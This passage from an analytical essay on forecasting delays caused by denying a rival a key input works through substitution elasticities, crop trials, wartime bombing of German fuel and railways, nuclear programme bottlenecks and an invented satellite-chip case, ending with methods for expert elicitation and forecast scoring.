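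Boehm and colleagues then estimated elasticities of substitution by comparing the six months before the earthquake with the six months after. The brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Firms in the United States | Japanese materials and other materials | All materials and labour or machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese subsidiaries | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.43) | 0.03 (0.03 to 0.67) |
| Other multinationals | 0.62 (0.16 to 0.69) | 0.04 (0.04 to 0.51) |
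| Firms that are not multinationals | 0.42 (0.26 to 0.58) | 0.03 (0.03 to 1.68) |

The figures in the last column are less certain than they look, because the intervals extend far upwards. When Boehm and colleagues gave larger firms more weight, the estimate for the subsidiaries rose from 0.03 to 0.24.

The subsidiaries probably did worst because 86 per cent of their imported parts came from their own corporate group, and such parts are often specialised. A factory can find another supplier of steel more easily than of a gearbox designed for one car. But this can't be the whole explanation, because firms with almost no trade within their own group also had a low elasticity.

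These estimates apply to an interruption of a few months. The subsidiaries could expect their suppliers to reopen, so they had little reason to redesign a product around different parts. A government that expects a denial to last for years has much more reason to do so. A short interruption also limits the delay, since even a programme that could replace nothing would be only about six months late if the supply returned after six months.

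### What crop trials found

The hard ceiling comes from Liebig's law, which has been tested on crops. *The von Liebig Hypothesis* (Paris 1992) compared five formulas on a well-known set of trials in which maize received different amounts of nitrogen and phosphorus. The best fit was a version of Liebig's law in which the scarcer nutrient sets the yield, but each extra kilogram of it adds less than the one before. A companion paper, *The Return of von Liebig's “Law of the Minimum”*, found that Liebig's law also gave the best fit for cotton grown with different amounts of nitrogen and water.

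*A Nonparametric Approach to the von Liebig-Paris Technology* (Chambers and Lichtenberg, 1994) reports that Paris's tests rejected the simplest form of Liebig's law, in which yield rises in a straight line with the scarcest nutrient. The tests also rejected, though less firmly, a smooth curve that lets one nutrient partly replace another. An earlier team had used the same maize data and preferred the smooth curve, but had compared it only with the straight-line version of the law.

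Single-chokepoint estimates assume that output is proportional to the scarce input. If returns diminish, a crop that loses 30 per cent of its scarce nutrient loses less than 30 per cent of its yield. A single-chokepoint estimate can therefore overstate the delay even if the forecaster is right that the input has no substitute.

Later trials were less favourable to the law. Berck, Geoghegan and Stohs (1998), in *A strong test of the von Liebig hypothesis*, examined 12 experiments in the western United States that varied the water and nitrogen given to maize or wheat. If nitrogen is the limit, plots that differ only in surplus water should have the same yield. Berck and colleagues worked out 82 yield patterns consistent with the law, without assuming any particular curve. In eight of the 12 experiments, none of these patterns fitted the results.

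Soil varies across a field, which may explain some of the failures. Berck had shown earlier that a field can respond smoothly to fertiliser even if a single nutrient limits growth at each spot, because the limiting nutrient differs between spots. A weapons programme with many factories is more like the whole field than one spot in it.

The law holds better when the shortage is severe. Clayton, Lemanski and colleagues (2024), in *Two-way NxP fertilisation experiment on barley (Hordeum vulgare)*, grew barley in pots of very poor soil with 36 combinations of nitrogen and phosphorus. When phosphorus was below a critical level, it was close to a hard ceiling on growth, and adding nitrogen did almost nothing. Above that level, nitrogen had a strong effect and extra phosphorus had hardly any.

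### German fuel in 1944

Before the war, Germany built plants that turned coal into liquid fuel because it expected a blockade to stop its oil imports. By 1944 nearly all its aviation fuel came from these plants. Allied bombers began attacking them in May that year. According to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production*, the plants' output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September, a loss of 97 per cent.

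The raids on Schweinfurt cost Germany less than half of its ball bearings. The effect on output depends heavily on how much of an input is lost. Under the constant-elasticity formula, with an input share of 10 per cent and an elasticity of 0.5, a programme that loses a third of its supply keeps 95 per cent of its output, while one that loses 97 per cent keeps about 23 per cent.

Germany also had few unimportant uses of fuel left to cut. It was already making petrol from coal to cope with scarcity, and Harrison infers that each extra ton was already very valuable. Harrison concludes that German oil was arguably not an exception to Olson's argument that economies adapt, since the coal plants were a substitute for imported oil.

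A substitute kept German aircraft flying for more than four years, until the bombers destroyed it. So a rival's success in adapting to one denial is weak evidence that it will adapt to the next. It has probably already used its easiest replacements, and the other side may now know where they are.

The ceiling still took time to have an effect, because Germany had large stocks of fuel and repaired the plants faster than the Allies expected. Harrison writes that the Allies could have prevented the repairs by bombing repeatedly but did not. That is hard to reconcile with the 651 attacks on oil targets that Maxwell Air Force Base counts between May 1944 and May 1945. The official American survey made a narrower criticism, that the raids should have started sooner and been more frequent. To maintain the denial, the Allies dropped more than 200,000 tons of bombs on oil targets, and only about 15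 per cent hit what they were aimed at.

### Replacements with the same bottleneck

The British investigators who studied the bombing after the war thought that attacks on the railways did more to end Germany's fuel supply than attacks on the fuel plants. Without trains, the plants could not get supplies, and nobody could distribute the fuel already in stock. This was not a neutral judgement, because the report's lead author, Solly Zuckerman, had been responsible for the wartime plan to bomb French railways. But the investigators had good evidence that the attacks stopped the trains. They compared traffic in 31 German railway districts month by month through 1944, and found that it fell steeply from August in the 23 districts that the Allies bombed but not in the other eight.

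German firms could replace a lost factory with several small ones, or a missing component with one from another region, but both needed trains. Without trains, firms had only their stockpiles, which ran out.

War production fell one or two months after rail traffic did. This second link is less certain because it rests on ten monthly figures from a period when, as Harrison notes, everything in Germany was collapsing at once. The investigators checked whether lost territory could explain the fall and found that it had little direct effect before 1945.

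Scale also mattered, because trains can go round one broken bridge. The Allies did not have enough control of the air to attack bridges, junctions and canals all over Germany until 1944. American submarines similarly attacked Japan's shipping. Germany could trade overland with its neighbours, but Japan depended on ships, and by 1944 it had lost most of its trade with the territories it occupied. The American survey estimated that the blockade alone would have halved Japanese war production by August 1945.

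A chart of what a project requires can reveal a bottleneck of this kind. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) charts everything a wartime bomb programme needed, separating the steps that were all necessary from alternatives, such as the different ways to enrich uranium, only one of which was needed. Every path through the chart includes natural uranium, so a programme without any could not have built a bomb by any of these methods.

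### Heavy water and graphite

The German reactor programme could have used more than one material to slow its neutrons, but its scientists believed that only one would work. They measured graphite and wrongly ruled it out, perhaps because their sample was impure. British scientists made the same mistake until the Americans corrected them. Soviet physicists had published the correct result in the journal *Physical Review* in 1940, but the Germans seem not to have noticed. The Americans had also measured graphite, but the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded his colleague Enrico Fermi to keep their result secret.

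Germany therefore depended on heavy water, and the world's main heavy-water plant was in Norway. The Germans captured the plant when they invaded. The Allies then sabotaged it repeatedly and destroyed its stocks. Ord considers it unclear whether enough heavy water ever reached Germany for a plutonium programme.

Other problems besides the shortage of heavy water held the Germans back. In most of their experiments they arranged the uranium in layers, which is less efficient than spacing separate pieces in a lattice through the heavy water. They first tried a lattice in February 1945 and came very close to a working reactor, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. The German government had also committed far less to the project than the American government had to its own. So the shortage of heavy water probably delayed a German reactor, but nobody can say by how long.

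American analysts were wrong to call heavy water the limiting factor for the Soviet Union in 1949. The physics was the same for Germany and the Soviet Union, but Soviet scientists, unlike the Germans, knew that graphite worked. The analysts could have learned this from the paper of 1940.

A forecaster can rarely be sure what a rival doesn't know. Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies spied so little on the German programme while putting so much effort into sabotaging its heavy water. The Allies probably did not know why the Germans needed it so badly.

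Ignorance can also end quickly. Until 1943 Soviet physicists thought that a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and the material that slows the neutrons. Then their spies reported that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. Once they knew this was possible, the Soviets almost immediately discovered that they could arrange the uranium in a lattice instead. They no longer had to build an enrichment plant first.

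### Replacements that exist only on paper

Forecasters make the opposite mistake when they count a replacement as soon as someone can describe it. American, British and Soviet scientists tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges during the war, but all gave up. Small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got centrifuges to work afterwards with fairly minor changes, and the machines were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A 1942 forecast that relied on centrifuges for a wartime bomb would have been wrong, even though they could enrich uranium.

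A substitute method may work but need more money and labour than the rival can spare. Germany could in principle have avoided its heavy water problem by enriching uranium for a bomb instead. The United States spent about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget on enriching uranium. The gaseous diffusion plant alone took about a quarter of the budget, and 89 per cent of that went on building the plant rather than running it. About 500,000 people worked on the project at some point.

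New production also takes time to build up. Suppose a rival's programme needs 400 tonnes of a material, which would take four years to get at its usual supply of 100 tonnes a year. On the first day, that supply is cut off completely, and the rival starts building a plant that will eventually make 100 tonnes a year. Construction takes two years. The plant then makes 25 tonnes in its first year, 50 in its second, 75 in its third and 100 a year after that.

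| Assumption about the plant | Time to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| It produces 100 tonnes a year from the first day | 4 years | None |
| It produces 100 tonnes a year once built | 6 years | 2 years |
| It builds up to 100 tonnes a year over four years | 7.5 years | 3.5 years |
| It never produces anything | Never | Unlimited |

A forecast that includes construction time but omits the slow start underestimates the delay by a year and a half. The error would be larger if the design needed changes after the first year, as is common with new processes.

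Forecasters can also count the same resources twice. A rival might have three possible replacements, each able to cover half the shortage, but each needing the same 200 specialist engineers for two years. Together the three would cover one and a half times the shortage, but the engineers can only work on one at a time, so the first would be ready after two years, the second after four and the third after six, unless the rival can train or hire more engineers.

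Officially permitted supply can also exist only on paper. The United States had licensed H200 chips for China, but by July 2026 they had barely begun to arrive.

### Three questions

To test whether a missing input sets a hard ceiling, the forecaster should ask what the rival would give up if it lost another tenth of its supply. If the programme can do without whatever is given up, the hard ceiling is the wrong assumption for a loss of that size. Germany could take ball bearings out of machines that didn't need them, but by the autumn of 1944 it had to ground aircraft or stop vehicles to save fuel. The forecaster should then ask the same question about losses of half and nine-tenths, because the answer often changes.

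*Who has already made the replacement at the necessary scale, and how long did it take them?* A method in wide commercial use, such as buying gas from Norway, deserves much more weight than one that has worked only in a laboratory. The time others needed is only a starting point, because a rival may be quicker if it knows the method works or has stolen the design, and slower if it has fewer engineers. If even a quick rival would finish after the forecast date, the replacement should get no weight in that forecast, though it may matter a great deal in a longer one.

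The forecaster should look for an input that all the remaining routes need and estimate how much of it the rival can get, because it may limit the programme more than the input that the other side set out to deny. This shared input may be a material, as with uranium, or something as ordinary as trains, electricity or a small group of engineers.

A missing input can limit one part of a programme without limiting another. In a forecast for 2028, it is reasonable to treat China's lack of EUV machines as a limit on how many transistors SMIC can fit on a chip of a given size, but not on how many chips it can make.

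## Making an estimate that allows for substitution

A forecaster who finds that a rival can partly replace a missing input must still estimate when the rival will finish. The ten steps below start with a description of the programme and end with a range of dates.

| Step | What to decide | How a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the capability and the date without the denial | What counts as success, and when the rival would have achieved it anyway | People argue afterwards about whether it has happened |
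| 2. Draw the chain of inputs | What each task needs, and how much of it the denial blocks | The rival completes a task that the chart makes impossible |
| 3. List replacements and new supplies | How far to look beyond current practice | The rival buys equipment that has no place in the chart |
| 4. Describe each replacement | Its rate of exchange, adjustment time, maximum scale and cost | Several replacements need the same engineers |
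| 5. Set elasticity ranges | One range for the short run and one for the long run | The implied price is far from what the rival actually pays |
| 6. Find the rival's best combination | How much the rival will spend | The supposed plan leaves money or workers idle |
| 7. Look for the next bottleneck | What runs short once the first shortage eases | Stocks of the denied input pile up unused |
| 8. State a range with both tails | How likely each outcome is | The range narrows without new evidence |
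| 9. Name the evidence that would change it | What to look for, and by when | Surprising news leaves the date where it was |
| 10. Score the forecast | What to write down now | Nobody can say whether the forecast was right |

In this invented example, a rival's government plans to have 24 navigation satellites in orbit within four years. The satellites need radiation-resistant chips, which make up 20 per cent of the programme's cost. On the first day, the exporting countries cut off two thirds of the chip supply.

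### Fixing the starting point

The capability has to be something an outsider can check, such as 24 satellites transmitting for 30 days in a row. "A navigation system" is too vague, because the rival could declare success with 12 satellites, or with 24 that soon fail.

The date the rival would have finished without the denial is harder to estimate. Official schedules tend to be optimistic, so a forecaster should also look at how long similar programmes took when nobody interfered with them. If those programmes usually finished a year late, the first year of the rival's delay is no evidence that the denial is working.

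The rival may also have begun to adapt before the denial. After seizing Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. This helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect, according to *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026). *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) models firms that expect a cut-off and move production home beforehand. The adjustment time therefore starts when the rival could first see the denial coming, possibly years before the announcement.

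### Drawing the chain of inputs

*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) maps such a chain for an imaginary country's first nuclear weapons. The chart has about 200 tasks, 600 dependencies between them, and three alternative methods of enriching uranium. One side picks a few tasks to delay, for instance with an embargo on a machine. The rival sees this, switches to whichever enrichment method is now best, and spends spare money on speeding up the tasks that hold up the rest. A computer searches for the set of delays that makes the rival finish latest, even after the rival has adapted in these ways.

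| Tasks delayed | Weeks to finish with $380 million | Weeks to finish with $480 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 260 |
| One | 316 | 312 |
| Two | 350 | 340 |
| Three | 352 | 352 |
| Four | 368 | 368 |

The first two denials delay the rival by 90 weeks, and an extra $100 million shortens that delay by only ten weeks. With two denials, a rival that changes its plans as well as it can finishes only eight weeks sooner than one that never notices them. All three enrichment methods include the same step, and every set of denials the computer found delays that step.

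The best task to deny may be one that isn't currently holding up the project. Suppose a denial would delay any task on the project's longest chain by two weeks. Another task, off that chain, has two weeks to spare, but a denial would delay it by six. Denying that task would delay the whole project by four weeks, twice as much as denying a task on the longest chain.

Brown and colleagues used fictitious costs and assumed a fixed delay for each task, from four months to five years, so these dates aren't a forecast for any real country. Their method combines the delays correctly, but a forecaster still has to estimate each one, which requires knowing how well the rival can replace what it has lost.

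The forecaster should also mark on the chart how much of each input the denial blocks, and be especially careful when the figure is high. Clayton and colleagues argue that a country controlling 95 per cent of an input has disproportionately more power than one controlling 85 per cent, because at 85 per cent the target has real alternatives. Their argument is about coercion, but it also applies to delay. With an elasticity of 0.5, the satellite programme would take 8.5 years if it lost 85 per cent of its chips and 19 years if it lost 95 per cent.

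### From replacements to an elasticity

Suppose the forecaster's engineers find three ways for the rival to cope with the shortage of chips:

| Replacement or new supply | Needed for each missing chip | Ready after | Maximum scale | Cost compared with the old chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chips behind metal shielding | Three ordinary chips and a heavier satellite | A few weeks | Nearly all uses, if they pass radiation tests | 10 times |
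| Redesigned circuits that need fewer special chips | Weeks of engineers' time | A few months | Nearly all uses, if the redesign works | 250 times |
| A new factory at home | One chip of the same kind | 18 months | Half of the missing chips | Twice |

The factory is a supply response, so it belongs in the calculation as extra supply. The other two are substitution, and their costs give a rough elasticity. If the rest of the programme stays about the same size,

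elasticity = log(old supply ÷ remaining supply) ÷ log(cost of the dearest replacement in use ÷ old price).

The rival has a third of its chips left. If the ordinary chips pass their tests, the most expensive replacement costs ten times as much as the old chip, so the elasticity is log(3) ÷ log(10), or about 0.5. If they fail, the rival has to redesign its circuits at 250 times the old chip's price, and the elasticity is 0.2. If the redesign fails too, the elasticity is zero.

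The forecaster then has to allow for the elasticity changing over time. If it is 0.2 for the first 18 months, while engineers are still testing the ordinary chips, and 0.5 afterwards, the programme takes 6.1 years without the factory. It would take 8.1 years if the elasticity were 0.2 throughout, and 5.6 years if it were 0.5 throughout.

### Finding elasticities when data are thin

Few forecasters will know the costs this clearly. For AI chips, outsiders know little about which Chinese companies rent which chips abroad or how many chips are smuggled in, and the elasticities are mostly unknown. Even good researchers can end up with a very wide range of estimates, as Whitfill and Wu did for the elasticity between compute and research labour. A forecaster with no good reason to prefer either end of the range should calculate the delay for both.

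One solution is to borrow an elasticity from a similar case. Energy is the best-studied input. *A meta-analysis on the price elasticity of energy demand* (Labandeira, Labeaga and López-Otero, 2016), which the German gas forecasters cited, found that across all kinds of energy a 10 per cent price rise reduces use by an average of 1.9 per cent in the short run and 5.2 per cent in the long run. A forecaster who has only a short-run figure for another input might multiply it by about three to estimate the long-run one, though energy may not be typical.

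These figures need two corrections. First, they measure how buyers respond to a price. If output stays the same, dividing them by (1 − input share) converts them into elasticities of substitution, so an energy figure of 0.19 becomes 0.24 for an input with a 20 per cent share. Second, journals have tended to publish studies that found a strong response to prices and leave out those that found none, so the true averages, and the elasticities a forecaster should use, are probably lower.

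The forecaster should borrow only the elasticity and put the rival's own input share and losses into the formula.

Prices are better evidence, because they come from the rival itself. Rising memory prices in China, for example, showed in 2026 that the shortage there was real. If the forecaster can find out how much of its budget the rival now spends on the denied input, an approximation that Moll and colleagues used for German gas removes the need for an elasticity altogether:

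log(output) ≈ average of the old and new cost shares × log(fraction of the input still arriving).

Suppose spending on chips has risen from 20 to 43 per cent of the satellite budget. Using the average of the two shares, 31.5 per cent, we estimate that output runs at 71 per cent of its old pace and the work takes 5.7 years, compared with 5.6 years under the full formula. The approximation is less accurate when the share rises much further, and it fails if officials set an artificial price.

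Forecasters can also get useful estimates from the people who run such programmes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes asking managers at AI laboratories how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Suppose a laboratory spends equally on the two, and doubling both would double its progress. If its manager expects 17 per cent more progress from doubling the researchers alone, the implied elasticity of substitution is 0.2. If the manager expects 33 per cent, it is 0.5. To forecast the effects of a denial, a forecaster would do better to ask about halving the compute, since a laboratory might respond quite differently to a loss than to a gain. An experiment that gave teams random amounts of labour and compute would be more reliable than a survey, but much more expensive.

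Company statements can fill some of the gaps. Clayton and colleagues used language models to search earnings calls and analysts' reports for reactions to sanctions, tariffs and export controls. They found that Chinese firms responded to the chip controls by doing more research at home. This finding identifies a replacement but doesn't measure how much research makes up for a missing chip.

### Testing the experts

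If other methods fail, the forecaster can ask experts for ranges and test how good they are at giving them. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a method that safety analysts in the nuclear industry and many other fields have used. Each expert gives three numbers for an unknown quantity: a low one that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

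The experts also answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analysts already know or soon will. For the satellites, one question might be how many months an earlier programme took to approve a new chip. If an expert's ranges are honest and accurate, about one true answer in ten should fall outside them. With ten questions, such an expert would have a 7 per cent chance of missing three or more and only a 0.2 per cent chance of missing five or more.

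The analysts then weight each expert by their accuracy on these questions and by how narrow their ranges are. Accuracy varies far more between experts than narrowness does, so an expert can't make up for wrong answers by giving narrow ranges. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight.

Colson and Cooke warn that this method works best for things that someone could measure in principle, such as how poisonous a new substance is. If the outcome depends heavily on how people behave, there may be no real experts. A chip engineer can estimate how many ordinary chips would survive in orbit, but probably has no special insight into whether the rival's government would cancel its weather satellites to pay for them.

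### How much the rival will pay

The estimates so far assume that the rival keeps its other inputs at their original level. If it spends more on them, the delay depends heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, a rival that doubles every input except the special chips can still finish in four years, so the denial causes no delay. At 0.2, the same doubling takes only about a month off the 8.1 years.

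Launch capacity may also limit how much the extra money helps, although nobody has denied the rival launches. Satellites with shielding are heavier and need more launches. If the launch site can handle only 25 per cent more traffic, the rival can expand its other inputs by only 25 per cent, because extra satellites are useless without a launch. At an elasticity of 0.5, it then finishes in five years instead of four.

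Willingness to pay also affects the supply of the denied input. If the elasticity is 0.2 and only a third of the chips arrive, one more chip is worth 243 times its old price. Once the factory has doubled the supply, another chip is still worth nearly eight times the old price. If the elasticity is 0.5, an extra chip is worth nine times the old price before the supply doubles and just over twice the old price afterwards. A factory whose chips cost five times as much as the imports would therefore be worth running at full capacity at an elasticity of 0.2, but not at 0.5. So a forecaster who assumes a very low elasticity should rarely also assume that no new supply will appear.

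The best evidence of how much a government will give up for a programme is what it has already given up. Cancelled civilian projects, transferred engineers and purchases far above the market price show that it cares more about finishing soon than about saving resources. Stalin's government had the same priority when it mined very low-grade uranium ore.

### The range of finishing dates

The forecaster can now combine the elasticities with the new factory's possible effect on supply. Suppose the factory has a 30 per cent chance of never producing anything useful. If it works, it raises the supply of chips from one third to two thirds of the original after 18 months. Based on the engineers' reports, the forecaster assigns a probability of 40 per cent to the ordinary chips passing their tests, and 50 and 10 per cent to the other two elasticities.

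| Elasticity | Chance | Total time if the factory works (70%) | Total time if it fails (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.8 years | 12 years |
| 0.2 | 50% | 5.3 years | 8.1 years |
| 0.5 | 40% | 4.7 years | 5.6 years |

For example, with an elasticity of 0.2 and a working factory, the programme runs at 49 per cent of its planned pace for the first 18 months and completes about nine months of planned work. The factory then raises the pace to 86 per cent, so the remaining 3.26 years of planned work take 3.8 years, for a total of 5.3 years.

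Multiplying the chances gives the probability of each result. For example, the rival has a 35 per cent chance (50 per cent of 70 per cent) of finishing in 5.3 years. Here are the results in order of delay:

| Delay | Chance |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 28% |
| 15 months | 35% |
| 19 months | 12% |
| 2 years and 9 months | 7% |
| 4 years and 1 month | 15% |
| 8 years | 3% |

The single-chokepoint estimate is a delay of eight years, which has a 3 per cent chance of happening. The middle estimate is 15 months. The average is higher, at 23 months, because a few very long delays pull it up. The delay will probably be between nine months and about four years, with a small chance that it will be much longer.

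Different readers need different parts of this range. A defence ministry that has to be ready when the satellites start working should plan for the 28 per cent chance of a nine-month delay, or an even shorter one if the rival spends heavily. An official weighing the control against lost exports will care more about the average delay. If the forecaster reports only one number, it will be the wrong one for at least one of these readers.

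The table also assumes that the factory's success is independent of the elasticity. That might be wrong, since a country whose engineers can't redesign a circuit may not be able to build a chip factory either. If the factory always failed when the elasticity was zero, the chance of an eight-year delay would be 10 per cent instead of 3. But the factory could also be more likely to succeed when the elasticity is low, because a rival that can't replace the chips has more reason to make the factory work.

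### When output contradicts the input figure

Analysts must revise an estimate based on inputs when direct evidence of output contradicts it. If the rival has launched 12 satellites when analysts thought it had enough chips for six, then either more chips are arriving than they thought or each satellite needs fewer. They must change the forecast even if they don't know which explanation is right.

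The more directly evidence measures output, the more it should shift the forecast. Huawei's shipments in 2025 were finished chips, so they directly showed what Chinese customers could get, whereas the calcium from Bitterfeld was only an ingredient for making uranium metal. Still, the calcium should have led the analysts to re-examine their figure for ore. According to Steury, wartime aerial photographs of the plant had confirmed what the source there said about production. Steury also suggests that the analysts, most of them scientists, may have had little practice working with information from spies.

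The forecaster can work out in advance how much a new observation should matter. Suppose that after a year, satellite photographs of the rival's assembly halls suggest that the programme is running at about 70 per cent of its planned pace. The formula predicts 33 per cent at an elasticity of zero, 49 per cent at 0.2 and 71 per cent at 0.5. Because photographs can mislead, the forecaster estimates the probability of seeing such photographs at 60 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5, 20 per cent if it is 0.2, and almost zero if it is zero.

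Multiplying each of these by its original chance gives 0.6 × 40 = 24, 0.2 × 50 = 10 and 0, which add up to 34. The elasticity of 0.5 now has a chance of 24 ÷ 34, or 71 per cent, and the elasticity of 0.2 has the remaining 29 per cent. The average delay falls from 23 months to 16.

A fast pace could also mean that smugglers are bringing in more chips than anyone realised. If nothing could replace the chips but 70 per cent of them were getting through, the forecaster would see the same activity in the assembly halls. Better enforcement would work well against smuggling but much less well against the use of shielded ordinary chips, so the two explanations call for different responses. To tell them apart, the forecaster could examine a finished satellite or its parts, much as the American analysts in London read the markings on captured ball bearings.

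### Are the extra numbers just guesses?

Critics can object that this procedure replaces one doubtful number with a dozen, and that the arithmetic only makes guesses look scientific. Olaf Scholz complained similarly about the economists who forecast the effect of losing Russian gas. A forecaster who wanted a short delay could get one by assuming a high elasticity and a reliable factory.

But the single-chokepoint estimate relies on the same guesses, with the elasticity set at exactly zero and the factory's chance of failing at 100 per cent. These assumptions are unusually confident, and they are easy to miss because nobody has to write them down.

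Writing the numbers down also shows which of them matter most. In the satellite case, the average finishing time is 5.2 years if the factory works and 7.5 years if it doesn't, a difference of 2.3 years. Changing the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.5 changes the finishing time by only about 1.2 years. An intelligence agency with one good source available should therefore use it to find out whether the factory works. Smuggling could matter as much as the elasticity. If the factory fails and the elasticity is 0.2, raising the share of chips that gets through from 33 to 40 per cent shortens the programme from 8.1 years to 6.9.

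The objection is right about precision. A forecaster who has guessed most of the numbers should say "one to two years", not "15 months", and should say which numbers are guesses. Choosing the numbers before calculating the delay also helps, because nobody can then adjust them to get a convenient answer. If plausible values give delays from three months to ten years, the delay is unknown, and a government shouldn't base a policy on the middle of that range.

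Extra detail doesn't always improve an estimate. For the Soviet bomb, taking the date of the first Soviet reactor and adding the 31 months the Americans needed to get from their first reactor to their first bomb test would have given a better forecast than the CIA's more elaborate reasoning. A forecaster should always work out a simple estimate like this alongside the detailed one and be able to explain any large difference between them.

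### Warning signs

The clearest sign of a problem with a forecast is that it stays the same when its inputs change. The CIA, for example, kept its date of mid-1953 for a Soviet bomb even after raising its estimate of Soviet uranium. A forecaster can test for this by doubling the rival's supply in the calculation. If the date hardly moves, the forecast depends on something else, and the forecaster should tell readers what it is.

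A warning in the text does not replace a wide range of dates. In its first estimate, in October 1946, the CIA called a forecast of Soviet production over the next ten years "at best educated guesswork", according to Steury. The later forecasts still gave a single most probable date. The agency's Office of Reports and Estimates wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet atomic programme. A forecast is unlikely to get the attention it needs if it is one paragraph in a report about something else.

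The rival's purchases can also reveal a mistake in the estimate. A government that is years away from having enough of an input has little reason to buy large amounts of equipment that is useless without it. If it buys the equipment anyway, it may be wasting its money, but it probably knows more about its own supplies than foreign analysts do. Similarly, if a country has lost two thirds of an input and nobody there is paying more for it, either the shortage isn't real or the input is less important than it seemed.

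### Scoring the forecast

Nobody can score an estimate of delay directly, because nobody can observe when the rival would have reached its goal without the denial. The forecaster should therefore record predictions that someone can check along the way. For the satellites, these could include whether the factory produces chips within 18 months, what the chips cost after a year, and how many satellites the rival has launched by the end of the second year.

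A common measure for yes-or-no predictions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecaster who gives the factory a 70 per cent chance of working scores 0.09 if it works and 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of skill because good forecasters are sometimes unlucky, but a forecaster who averages above 0.25 over many predictions would have done better to say 50 per cent each time.

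If a forecaster gives many 80 per cent ranges, about eight in ten should contain the true answer. If only five in ten do, the ranges are too narrow, and the forecaster should make the next ones wider.

A forecaster can sometimes roughly check the delay itself by working out what it implies would have happened without the denial. Moll and colleagues point out that anyone who still believes that losing Russian gas reduced Germany's output by 12 per cent has to believe that the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12 per cent. Similarly, if the satellites are ready after five years and someone claims that the denial delayed them by three, then without the denial the rival would have had to finish a four-year programme in two years.
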